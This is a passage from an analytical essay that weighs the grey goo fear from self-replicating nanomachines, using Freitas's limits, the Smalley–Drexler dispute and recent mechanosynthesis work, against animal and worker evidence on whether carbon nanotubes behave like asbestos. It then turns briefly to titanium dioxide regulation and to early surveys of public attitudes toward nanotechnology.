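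The sum was never meant to supply that reason. Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals, and he pointed out that the bottle would run dry long before the machines outweighed the planets. He also wrote that assemblers would need materials, energy and instructions. To get from the bottle to the biosphere, one has to make at least four further assumptions:

- The machines find enough energy wherever they go.
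- They can take apart whatever they meet, such as leaves, soil or bone, and make it into parts.
- They can get rid of their waste heat.
- They can move, or something carries them, to fresh material.

Each of these is a separate engineering problem. The second is especially hard, and the comparison with enzymes makes it look easier than it is. An enzyme works fast because it performs one reaction on one kind of molecule. An omnivorous machine would need a way to process every kind of molecule in its food.

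### Freitas's limits

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, quantified these assumptions in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), where he used "ecophagy" to mean the consumption of the whole living environment. Finney, in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), had several concerns about the paper but thanked Freitas for bringing "hard numbers" to a debate that had mostly been about generalities.

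Freitas started with a more capable machine than Drexler's. He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, of which 23% is carbon. If nothing stopped them, the descendants of one such machine could turn all that carbon into more machines in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. The rest of the planet was not at risk, because ordinary rock holds far too little energy to run the machines.

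He then considered what would slow the machines down. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single release site, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. This limit slows accidents much more than attacks, because a laboratory accident has one release site and releasing machines from a million evenly spaced sites would require a plan. A shortage of chemical elements could also slow copying. The designs of the time contained far more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could slow copying by a factor of up to 41.

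Freitas's most important limit is heat. With the methods engineers could foresee, building a kilogram of carbon-rich machinery would release about 100 megajoules (MJ). The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of the surface temperature. The shortest possible time for the last doubling, when the machines convert the second half of the biosphere, is therefore the heat they release divided by the Earth's spare capacity to radiate, after subtracting the sunlight it absorbs. Converted from seconds, his results include these:

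| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C of warming) | 14 hours | 2 months | 19 months |
| 27°C | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100°C | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

At 100 MJ per kilogram, machines that tried to finish in "a matter of days", as Drexler had put it, would boil the biomass before they could convert it all. Faster copying would save little time. In one of Freitas's examples, the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds and keep the surface at 27°C. They reach the heat limit after converting only 0.001% of the world's biomass, and the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months. Freitas estimates that a runaway that warms the Earth by about 4°C would take some 20 months, but this covers only the last doubling. By his own rule, the whole heat-limited phase would last about twice as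 long, and people would have plenty of time to notice in either case.

This conclusion depends on the figure of 100 MJ. Drexler had calculated that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory release as little as 0.1 MJ per kilogram, in which case the last doubling could take 17 minutes. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. He also noted that living things, after eons of evolution, still use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. This is a good reason to doubt the first column of the table, although it doesn't show that physics forbids such efficiency.

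Another of Freitas's scenarios is much less reassuring. Machines made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen might float in the air, powered by sunlight and using carbon dioxide as raw material. Freitas calculated that, if the wind did not slow their spread, this "grey dust" would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days. Instruments of the time could detect a change of about 1%, which would leave roughly three and a half hours to respond. As a defence, he proposed launching 88 kilograms of net-carrying robots from each of a million sites. Someone would have to invent and stockpile these robots beforehand, using nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's.

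So Freitas did not show that grey goo was impossible, and his recommendations make clear that he didn't think he had. He asked for an immediate international moratorium on building self-replicating foraging machines, and for satellites to watch the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots. But he thought replicators able to eat the biosphere were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because each would need a long period of deliberate and very careful design.

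### From two paragraphs to the newspapers

Freitas was responding to an essay that Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy argued that people should give up certain lines of research in biotechnology, computing and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits the essay with introducing many watchdog groups, including the ETC Group, to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades.

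The idea was older than Drexler's book. Freitas and Merkle trace the worry about replicators that live off the natural environment to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. In Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), a swarm of nanobots evolves beyond its makers' control. The law-review article *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* treats the novel as part of the policy debate and refers readers to Dyson's sceptical 2003 review of it. When Prince Charles asked the Royal Society to consider nanotechnology's environmental and social risks, the press ran many stories about grey goo. The society's 2004 report set that scenario aside as too remote to concern regulators.

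The story changed as it spread. In Drexler's book, engineers had built the dangerous machines to be tough and omnivorous, and the accident was their release. In the popular versions, machines built for some other purpose acquired these abilities by themselves. This change makes the story more dramatic, but it also makes the second of the four assumptions much harder to believe. None of this publicity included a design for a machine that could live on leaves and soil.

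### Could anyone build an assembler?

The chemist Richard Smalley tried to end the argument by showing that assemblers were impossible. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a molecule of sixty carbon atoms, and his objections carried weight. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he calculated that a single assembler would take millions of years to make one mole of a product (12 grams, for carbon). Assemblers would therefore have to copy themselves to be useful, and he gave two reasons why they could not. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that every atom in a reaction is sensitive to its neighbours, so an assembler would need many manipulators to control them all, and there is no room for so many at that scale. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that the atom being moved would stick to the manipulator and often could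 not be released in the right place.

Drexler, Freitas, Ralph Merkle and others replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, so an assembler could fix one to a surface and hold the other with a single tool. They accepted that some reactions have the sticky-finger problem but denied that all do. Their best argument was that ribosomes, which build proteins in every living cell by joining amino acids in a prescribed order, could not work if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental obstacles.

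Smalley granted the point about ribosomes in an exchange with Drexler that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003. He then made his strongest argument, which was that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and this limits what they can make. Biology produces wood and bone but cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. To do precise chemistry without water, Drexler's machines would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his designs did not rely on enzymes and would hold reactive molecules apart until the right ones met in the right position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together in this way would usually give the wrong product.

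Drexler's argument from the ribosome is an analogy, and it supports less than he wanted. One working example is enough to refute the claim that positional assembly is impossible in general. But it is weak evidence that a dry machine can build diamond, because the ribosome relies on water and enzyme chemistry. Smalley made the opposite mistake when he concluded that because nobody knows how to do this, nobody ever can.

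Even if Smalley had been completely right, he would not have ruled out grey goo, because bacteria already replicate themselves and live off the natural world using wet chemistry. His objections apply to Drexler's dry machines, not to what someone might build from proteins. Each man also accused the other of endangering support for nanotechnology, so both had reasons to care how the public saw assemblers, but those motives have no bearing on whose chemistry was correct.

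### Factories instead of replicators

Drexler himself made the argument that did most to weaken the fear. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They disputed the premise, shared by Smalley and most of the public, that useful molecular manufacturing requires swarms of self-copying machines. They proposed desktop-sized factories in which specialised nanoscale machines stay fixed in place and pass parts to one another. Such machinery can be very productive without copying itself, moving about or using natural resources.

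*You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) describes such a factory as a large box with "no more mobility than a desktop printer". It would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm, so manufacturers would have no reason to attempt the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. Drexler adds that researchers had begun dropping small self-replicating systems from their designs more than a decade earlier. His 1992 book, *Nanosystems*, describes fixed machines and conveyor belts.

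This removes the feature that made bacteria a good comparison. A bacterium has to find its own food, carry its own instructions and reproduce, whereas a factory gets prepared materials, power and instructions from its owner and stops if someone cuts the supply. In Bartha's model from the first section, this is a critical disanalogy, because uncontrolled spread depends on the abilities that the factory lacks. The comparison suited Drexler's 1986 designs much better, which he had based partly on biology. In 2004 he wished he had described the factories sooner.

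Phoenix and Drexler's argument covers only what engineers would have reason to build. Drexler states that runaway replication "is not forbidden by physical law". He regards the chief danger as what people choose to do with powerful technologies while they compete for wealth and military advantage. A lack of commercial incentive would not stop someone who wanted a weapon, although Drexler thought powerful weapons that do not replicate were a far more serious danger. He also regretted the scenario's name, and thought it would have attracted less attention if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". That name would also have described more accurately the part of the fear he still accepted.

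### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

Twenty-three years after the exchange with Smalley, nobody has built a desktop factory or an assembler of the kind Drexler described. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) calls the molecular factory a long-term goal and distinguishes several things that the public debate had conflated. A molecular machine has moving parts, an assembler guides chemical reactions, a manufacturing system coordinates many machines, and a self-replicating system makes working copies of itself. Building one of these does not give engineers the next, just as a semiconductor plant doesn't produce more semiconductor plants.

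The most relevant progress is at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. It practises *mechanosynthesis*, making chemical bonds by pushing molecules together in exact positions. Researchers usually move atoms with the sharp tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, but the arrangement of atoms in the tip is hard to know or control. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this setup by standing tall, specially designed molecules on a surface and moving a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule both produces an image of the chip and reacts with it. The researchers removed a single chosen hydrogen atom from the chip in 27 of 28 trials, with no voltage applied.

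In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used the method to add atoms. They cleared two hydrogen atoms from a chosen spot on the chip, then brought a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms towards it in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the pair, until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the molecule away, its bond to the carbon broke and the pair stayed on the chip. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. They also attached a second pair to the first to make a four-carbon chain, and placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the same company, also reports removing single silicon atoms at controlled positions.

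The molecular tool works as a single "finger", and it lets go because the chemists chose a molecule in which the bond to the tool is the one that breaks. Simple mechanical motion can therefore carry out at least a few reactions precisely, without water or enzymes, so Smalley's general claim in the 2003 dispute was wrong. His weaker claim, that the method would suit only a few reactions and products, is still open.

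This work is still very far from producing a replicator. The carbon experiments ran at 4 kelvin (–269°C), and the X contains 18 carbon atoms, whereas Freitas's smallest replicator has 70 million. If each step succeeded 93% of the time and nobody corrected mistakes, a sequence of nine steps would succeed about half the time, and a sequence of a hundred about once in 1,400 attempts. Researchers can inspect each result and try again elsewhere, but a machine that copied itself would have to find and fix its own errors. Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, similarly regards the carbon work as only a step towards molecular assemblers.

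Automation could shorten the distance. *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (AZoNano, 2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that manipulates individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company Atomic Machines has raised $250 million for a system that works at a larger scale, building micro-machines directly from code. Neither project involves a machine that copies itself.

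### Which parts of the fear were refuted

Two arguments refute, as far as arguments can, the fear that grey goo would escape as a by-product of ordinary molecular manufacturing. Phoenix and Drexler showed that productive machinery doesn't need the dangerous abilities, and Freitas gave reasons to think that they would not appear by chance. The arguments support each other, but neither depends on the other. Both would be weaker if manufacturers had a reason to build machines that forage for their own materials, for example to clean up oil spills or mine low-grade ore. An accident with such machines would be closer to Drexler's original scenario, in which someone builds a capable replicator on purpose and then loses control of it.

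The claim that self-replicating machines could destroy the biosphere in days is wrong if building them releases anything like 100 MJ per kilogram, as every method Freitas could foresee would. It might be right if engineers ever came close to the theoretical minimum energy release. The energy argument also doesn't apply to grey dust, because those machines would do their damage by blocking sunlight long before they had converted much carbon.

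The fear of a deliberately built replicator is untested. No precaution prevented one, because nobody has come close to being able to build it. Forty years without grey goo therefore show neither that it is impossible nor that the danger is real. People who cite it as a scare that came to nothing, as some do in arguments about AI, are right only about the risk of an accident. The case for taking deliberate construction seriously still rests on the existence of bacteria and the absence of any physical law against an artificial equivalent. This shows that the hazard is possible, but not how likely anyone is to build such a machine.

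## Carbon nanotubes and asbestos: animal experiments and worker studies

Carbon nanotubes are tubes of rolled carbon sheets, about 1 to 200 nanometres wide, with one wall or many. Toxicologists could test the comparison with asbestos because it relied on a specific causal mechanism, the same one as in the fibre B example in the first section. The rule behind it, which they call the *fibre pathogenicity paradigm*, is that fibres harm the lung and its lining when they are thin enough to inhale, long, and durable in the body. If the rule holds for nanotubes, experiments should show that long, stiff ones cause *mesothelioma* and that short or tangled ones do not. Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and in humans it comes mostly from asbestos.

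### From asbestos to fibres in general

The rule grew out of experiments in the 1970s, which Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues (2025) review in *A Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of … Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes in the Lung*. The American pathologist Mearl Stanton proposed in 1972 that durable fibres cause cancer because they are fibres, whatever their chemistry. In 1981 he and his colleagues published tests of 72 fibrous materials. In Germany, Friedrich Pott injected dusts into the abdomens of animals and concluded in 1974 that a dust's ability to cause cancer depended on the shape of its particles.

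Stanton and Pott put the fibres directly into the body cavities because it was very hard to obtain enough fibres of a chosen length for a long inhalation study. Later work partly filled this gap. In 1986 Davis and colleagues compared long and short fibres of the same mineral, amosite (brown asbestos), so length was the main difference. Rats that inhaled the long fibres developed lung tumours, and two developed mesothelioma. Rats that inhaled the short fibres developed neither. In 1989 McDonald and colleagues examined lung tissue from 78 people who had died of mesothelioma and 78 who had died of other causes. The risk of mesothelioma rose with the concentration of amphibole fibres (a family that includes blue and brown asbestos) longer than 8 micrometres, or thousandths of a millimetre.

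The usual explanation, as with fibre B, is that macrophages, the cells that clear the lung, cannot deal with long fibres. Otelea, Oancea and colleagues (2023) report in *Club Cells* that when a macrophage meets a particle it cannot digest, its outer membrane and digestive compartments are damaged, and it releases signals that start chronic inflammation. Toxicologists call this "frustrated phagocytosis". The argument about nanotubes therefore began with the prior association that Bartha's model requires, and the evidence for that association included an experiment that changed the length of the fibres but kept the mineral the same. Nobody yet knew whether nanotubes would behave like the other fibres.

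### Nanotubes in the abdomen

In a 2008 pilot study, Poland and colleagues injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdomen of each mouse. The material was long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, long or short amosite, or carbon black, a powder of roughly round particles. Within a week, the long nanotubes and the long amosite caused inflammation and *granulomas*, which are clumps of immune cells around foreign material. The other materials caused little or none. The study was far too short to detect cancer, but it showed an early step of the asbestos mechanism and linked it to fiber length.

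In the same year, Takagi and colleagues looked for tumours in mice with only one working copy of p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. They chose these mice because they develop cancer quickly. Each mouse received an injection of 3 milligrams of material. Mesothelioma developed in 14 of the 16 mice given MWCNT-7, a straight, multi-walled nanotube made in Japan, and in 14 of the 18 given blue asbestos. None of the mice given fullerenes, which are ball-shaped carbon molecules, developed it, so carbon alone was not the cause.

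Critics reasonably objected that the dose was too high. Scaled by body weight, 3 milligrams in a 25-gram mouse is equivalent to about 8 grams in a 70-kilogram person. In response, Takagi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with 3, 30 and 300 micrograms, the lowest being a thousandth of the original dose. These doses caused mesothelioma in 5, 17 and 19 mice respectively, out of 20 in each group, though the mice were unusually susceptible.

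Sakamoto and colleagues had meanwhile found mesothelioma in six of seven ordinary rats after a single injection of MWCNT-7 into the scrotum. None of the rats given blue asbestos had developed it after a year. Sakamoto's group pointed out that the nanotube dose contained many more fibres, so the result doesn't show that nanotubes are more potent than asbestos.

Muller and colleagues reported in 2009 that nanotubes had not increased mesothelioma in rats over two years. It developed in 5 of 150 rats given nanotubes, 1 of 26 controls and 9 of 26 given asbestos. This result did not refute the comparison with asbestos, because the fibre rule predicted that nanotubes this small, about 11 nanometres wide and 0.7 micrometres long, would be harmless to the lining.

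In 2018 Sakamoto and colleagues tested both predictions in one experiment, injecting rats with seven kinds of nanotube at the same dose by weight. All 51 rats given one of the four straight kinds developed mesothelioma within a year. Only 2 of the 41 rats given one of the three tangled kinds did, and the researchers judged both tumours to be spontaneous. All seven materials were carbon nanotubes, so the results clearly show that shape matters more than the name of the material.

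Injection bypasses the nose, the airways and the macrophages of the lung, so these experiments establish a hazard but give almost no information about risk. Injection does have a good record as a test of hazard. *Impact of carbon-based fibers morphologies on their carcinogenic potential* (Wagner, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) reports that every type of asbestos that has caused mesothelioma in people also causes it in injected rats. Durable granular dusts do not cause it, even at 80 milligrams per rat.

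### Why thickness matters

A tube's thickness largely determines whether it stays straight. A solid round rod's resistance to bending is the stiffness of its material multiplied by π*d*⁴/64, where *d* is the diameter. Rigidity therefore grows with the fourth power of the diameter, and a tube 40 nanometres wide is about 4⁴, or 256, times as rigid as one 10 nanometres wide. Nanotubes are hollow, so the exact ratio changes if the proportions of their walls differ. Thin tubes curl up and tangle, and macrophages can engulf them more easily or wall them off in granulomas.

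In 2014 Rittinghausen and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer institute for toxicology in Hannover, found that tubes about 37 nanometres wide still caused mesothelioma in injected rats. Earlier negative studies had used much thinner tubes, but most of those were also short, so it was unclear whether thinness or shortness had protected the animals. In February 2026 Wagner and colleagues, at the same institute, published a study designed to separate the two. They could not buy suitable tubes longer than 5 micrometres and between 10 and 30 nanometres wide, so they had some made.

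Researchers injected rats with either 0.1 billion or 1 billion long fibres and followed them for up to two years. Measuring doses by fibre count instead of weight makes a large difference, because 1 billion single-walled tubes weighed less than a hundredth of a milligram, whereas 0.1 billion asbestos fibres weighed 0.65 milligrams. The table gives the number of rats with mesothelioma in each group of 50.

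| Material | Average width | 0.1 billion fibres | 1 billion fibres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amosite asbestos | 370 nm | 17 | not tested |
| Fragments of ordinary carbon fibre | about 1,300 nm | 0 | 5 |
| Many-walled nanotubes | about 30 nm | 2 | 1 |
| Many-walled nanotubes | about 20 nm | 2 | 0 |
| Many-walled nanotubes | about 11 nm | 1 | 0 |
| Single-walled nanotubes, partly in bundles | about 7 nm | 1 | 4 |

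None of the 50 control rats developed mesothelioma, and only the asbestos group showed a statistically significant difference from them. Wagner and colleagues nevertheless conclude, based on where the tumours grew, that the limit for harmless many-walled tubes probably lies between 20 and 30 nanometres. Spontaneous mesothelioma in these rats usually begins in the lining around the testes and stays there, but two of the three tumours in the 30-nanometre groups did not fit that pattern. The inference is reasonable as pathology, but it is weak evidence for a limit because it depends on two rats and the higher dose produced fewer tumours than the lower one. The study supports much more strongly the broader claim that long tubes below 30 nanometres are far less dangerous to the lining than asbestos or the thicker tubes.

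The single-walled tubes complicate the rule because each is less than 2 nanometres wide and very flexible. But many of them had stuck together in rope-like bundles, and a macrophage that meets a bundle has to deal with the length and rigidity of the whole bundle. It is uncertain whether the tubes caused the four tumours at the higher dose, because two were tiny growths around the testes. If they did, the rule would still hold, provided it is applied to the bundles rather than to individual tubes.

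Thicker tubes are not always more dangerous either. In experiments that put nanotubes into the lungs, tubes about 150 nanometres wide have caused few or no mesotheliomas, although similar tubes readily cause them when injected into the abdomen. Fewer of the very thick tubes seem to reach the lining. The most dangerous tubes are apparently too stiff for a macrophage to engulf fully but still slender enough to migrate.

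### What happens when rats inhale nanotubes

The first evidence that breathing nanotubes could contribute to cancer came from a 2014 experiment in mice, in which nanotubes promoted lung tumours that a chemical had started. Sargent and colleagues gave the chemical to one group of mice but not to another, then had some mice in each group breathe MWCNT-7 for three weeks. Lung tumours developed in 28 of 54 mice given only the chemical and in 38 of 42 exposed to both. Nanotubes alone made almost no difference, with tumours in 13 of 49 mice, compared with 13 of 56 that breathed clean air.

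Two years later, Kasai and colleagues published the only two-year inhalation study of any carbon nanotube to date. Their rats breathed MWCNT-7 for six hours a day, five days a week, at 0.02, 0.2 or 2 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Lung cancer increased in males at the two higher concentrations and in females at the highest. No rat developed mesothelioma, though some had scarring and excess cell growth in the lining of the chest.

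Rats that inhale asbestos seldom develop mesothelioma either, so the missing mesotheliomas don't show that the comparison with asbestos fails. *Dose–Response Relationships for Lung Tumor and Pleural Mesothelioma Induction* (Maeno, Hojo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the asbestos inhalation studies that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had listed. In 33 of them no rat developed mesothelioma of the chest, in 10 a single rat did, and in 9 two or more did. Most of these studies therefore missed the best-known cause of mesothelioma, so a negative result from the same kind of test can't rule out that a nanotube causes it. Part of the problem is that fibres may take decades to reach the lining of a human chest, while a rat lives for two or three years.

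Maeno and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in an experiment published in August 2026. They put MWCNT-7 directly into rats' windpipes once a week for 13 weeks, then observed the animals for another 91 weeks, so the fibres entered early in the rats' lives and had time to act.

| Weekly dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Nanotubes in the lung at week 13 (mg) | Rats with lung tumours | Rats with mesothelioma of the chest |
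|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| 0.0175 | 0.03 | 3 of 39 | 0 of 39 |
| 0.07 | 0.19 | 7 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| 0.28 | 0.98 | 7 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| 0.42 | 1.37 | 3 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Mesothelioma rose steeply with the dose. Lung tumours seem to level off, but many rats at the two highest doses died of mesothelioma before a lung tumour could develop. The lung results agree well with those of the inhalation study. Lung tumours increased significantly at 0.19 milligrams of nanotubes in the lung in this experiment and at 0.15 milligrams when rats breathed the tubes, and neither study found a significant increase at 0.03 milligrams or less. The tubes were also durable, with about 80 to 90% of the two highest doses still in the lungs at the end of the two years.

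The mesothelioma results are harder to apply to people who breathe nanotubes. Fluid from the chest cavities of the inhalation study's most exposed rats contained about 1,500 fibres, whereas Maeno and colleagues found about 20,000 even in their lowest-dose group, which had no mesothelioma. Maeno's team used a stronger centrifuge to collect the fibres, but another team that put tubes into the windpipe and used the inhalation study's collection method also found 10 to 100 times as many fibres as that study. A sudden large dose may force fibres through the lung's surface.

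Animal experiments have confirmed the feared hazard for long, rigid nanotubes. They cause lung cancer in rats that breathe them and mesothelioma in rats when enough of them reach the lining. Researchers still don't know how many would reach the lining of a worker's chest over a career.

### Lung tumours from tangled tubes

The fibre rule correctly predicted that tangled tubes would spare the lining, but Ahmed and colleagues review two experiments that suggest these tubes are not safe. In 2020 Saleh and colleagues put two kinds of nanotube into rats' lungs, a thick straight one and a thin tangled one about 7 nanometres wide. Lung tumours developed in 1 of 19 control rats. Among rats given the thick tubes, they developed in 5 of 20 at the lower dose and 4 of 20 at the higher dose. Among those given the tangled tubes, they developed in 5 of 20 at the lower dose and 7 of 20 at the higher dose.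 No rat developed mesothelioma. In 2022 the same group tested double-walled tubes, which are also thin and flexible. Lung tumours developed in 7 of 24 rats at the highest dose and in 1 of 25 that received the liquid without tubes.

These groups are small, and several people who wrote the review also worked on the experiments, so replication by others would be valuable. The finding is plausible, however, because cancer in the lung can begin differently from cancer in its lining. In the chest cavity, rigid tubes pierce the cells of the lining but tangled ones do not. In the lung, macrophages engulf both kinds and release inflammatory signals, and persistent inflammation can lead to scarring and tumours.

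A rival explanation is *overload*, in which rats inhale so much insoluble dust that their macrophages stop clearing it. Almost any such dust can then cause lung tumours. In 2010 Pauluhn argued that overload explained the lung damage in rats that had inhaled thin tangled tubes for 13 weeks. Tangles are fluffy, so a small weight of them fills a large volume inside a macrophage. If Pauluhn is right, ordinary dust is a better analogy for tangled tubes than asbestos is, and the tumours may be less relevant to people, whose lungs respond differently to overload.

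Ahmed and colleagues doubt this explanation. Calculations for MWCNT-7 suggest that a rat's lung would need more than two centuries to clear half of even a small amount, so slow clearance may simply be how lungs respond to nanotubes. Maeno and colleagues add that overload in rats usually takes at least 1 milligram of dust per gram of lung, while the most exposed males in the two-year inhalation study had 0.76 milligrams per gram. But both arguments rest on data from a straight, rigid tube. Nobody has done a two-year inhalation study of tangled tubes, which would help most to settle the matter.

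Whichever explanation is right, the difference between tangled tubes and asbestos removed only one reason to think the tubes were dangerous, without giving any positive reason to think they were safe.

### How authorities classify nanotubes

IARC, the cancer agency of the World Health Organization, classifies hazards, not risks. In 2014 it placed MWCNT-7 in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". It relied on the injection experiments and Sargent's study of mice because the two-year inhalation study had not yet appeared. It placed all other carbon nanotubes in Group 3, "not classifiable", which means the evidence was inadequate, not that the tubes are harmless.

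The 2014 classification has not changed, and Maeno and colleagues were still citing it in August 2026. In January 2025, Ahmed and colleagues called on the agency to reassess the animal evidence, because most of the long-term lung studies came after its decision.

The European Union has gone further than IARC, whose decision applies to one commercial product. In 2024 the EU required suppliers to label any nanotube 30 to 3,000 nanometres wide and more than 5 micrometres long as a Category 1B carcinogen, meaning a presumed human carcinogen. The rule is based on the fibre paradigm and has the same gap. It does not cover a tangled tube 10 nanometres wide, even if the lung tumours in Saleh's rats were real. Maeno and colleagues suggest for this reason that a rule based on shape may not be adequate.

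### Studies of workers

The best recent evidence on people comes from NanoExplore, a European project that followed workers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Squillacioti, Charreau and colleagues (2024) analysed 136 of them in *Worse pulmonary function in association with cumulative exposure to nanomaterials*. To estimate past exposure, the researchers placed particle counters near the workstations for two to four days and multiplied the results by each person's years in the job, up to ten. They also measured how much air each worker could blow out in one second.

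Fifteen of the 129 workers with usable results, or 12%, fell below the lower limit of normal, a level that only 5% of healthy non-smokers fall below. A worker at the 75th percentile of exposure had about 50 to 70% higher odds of a low result than one at the 25th, depending on which marker of inflammation the researchers included in the model. They adjusted for smoking, age, sex, weight, ethnicity and physical activity. Workers with higher estimated exposure also had more inflammatory molecules in their breath.

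The study raises concern about the lungs of people who work with nanomaterials, but it reveals little about nanotubes because the counters registered any particle from 10 to 300 nanometres wide, whatever its shape or origin. The researchers also used a few days of measurements to estimate exposure over as much as ten years of work. When they extended the estimate to 20 years, most of the associations were no longer statistically significant.

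Squillacioti and colleagues also cite a Taiwanese study of nanomaterials in general, which followed 124 workers from 14 plants for six months. Some measures of lung function declined more in these workers than in unexposed ones, but the study found no link between exposure and markers of inflammation. Both studies fit the idea that inhaling very small particles irritates the airways. Neither was designed to detect cancer, and poor airflow has many causes besides fibres.

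In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended that workers breathe no more than 1 microgram of carbon nanotubes per cubic metre of air, averaged over a working day. This was about the lowest concentration that its standard method could measure reliably. In the two-year rat study, the lowest concentration that caused lung cancer was 200 times this limit, and the study found no increase at 20 times the limit. That margin is reassuring for workplaces that meet the limit, but the limit is only a recommendation, and a human career lasts twenty times as long as the rats' exposure did. Nanotubes in workplace air also tend to be in clumps, which probably lowers the risk of mesothelioma but, given the results with tangled tubes, may do less to lower the risk of lung cancer.

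### Why the absence of known cancer cases settles little

No published study has linked a human cancer to carbon nanotubes. But mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person first breathes asbestos, and companies began making nanotubes in large quantities only in this century. The NanoExplore workers were on average 39 years old and had spent 6.7 years in their jobs. If as many as 1% of the 136 eventually developed mesothelioma because of their work, that would be one or two people, most likely in the 2040s or later.

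Japan shows how long the delay can be. Kanno (2025), in *Carcinogenicity assessment*, reports about 1,700 cases of mesothelioma a year there, with the number still rising among men, and attributes this to the country's late asbestos ban. Kanno adds that mesothelioma is rare and has one main cause, so doctors can usually trace a case to asbestos. Asbestos causes two to six times as many lung cancers as mesotheliomas, but the lung cancers often go unrecognised among the many with other causes. If nanotubes mainly cause lung cancer, as the inhalation study suggests, nobody may connect individual cases to them. Researchers would have to compare large groups of exposed and unexposed workers over decades and account for smoking.

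The early warning may also have prevented some of the harm. Kanno believes that the first animal results led large Japanese companies to keep nanotubes out of products that could release them into the open, and that this prevented a repeat of the asbestos disaster. This is plausible because the warning came before mass use and the companies had a strong interest in avoiding lawsuits. But Kanno gives no figures on what the companies would otherwise have sold and, as an author of the first mouse experiments, has a stake in showing that they mattered. Japan has no law that restricts nanomaterials, and Kanno has seen online videos of newer users handling carbon fibres without any apparent precautions.

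### Titanium dioxide, a danger that asbestos did not suggest

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, sunscreen and toothpaste, and for decades in sweets and chewing gum. Some of its particles are nanoscale, but they are roughly round, so anyone using asbestos as the only guide to nanomaterials would have had no reason to examine them, especially in food. Yet titanium dioxide has caused the European Union more regulatory trouble than nanotubes have, in two separate disputes that people often confuse.

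The first concerns eating titanium dioxide. In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider the food additive E171 safe. The body absorbs very little of it, but the particles may accumulate, and the authority could not rule out that they damage DNA. The European Union banned the additive in 2022 as a precaution. In 2023 a joint committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization weighed the same uncertainty differently and kept its view that the additive is safe in the amounts people eat.

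The second dispute is about inhaling the powder. In 2020 the European Commission classified titanium dioxide as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled in certain powder forms, relying heavily on a 1995 study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing large amounts. Manufacturers argued in court that the Commission's scientific advisers had misjudged how badly the rats' lungs were overloaded, because they had used the density of single particles. Titanium dioxide forms clumps, which are less dense, so the same weight of it fills more of a macrophage. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in August 2025. The judges found that the advisers had failed to take all the relevant factors into account, not that titanium dioxide is harmless. The ban on E171 remains in force because it rests on a different law and on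 doubts about swallowing the particles.

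## The feared public backlash: surveys and opinion experiments

Many scientists and officials expected the public to turn against nanotechnology, and later synthetic biology, as Europeans had turned against GM food in the 1990s. Social scientists could check this prediction by measuring public opinion, and they began doing so before most people had heard of either technology.

### "Wow to yuck"

Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a centre for nanotechnology and the environment at Rice University, brought the comparison to Congress in April 2003. She said that nanotechnology had a high "wow index". McCray quotes her as saying that concerns could turn any promising technology's "wow into yuck and ultimately into bankrupt", with GM organisms as her example.

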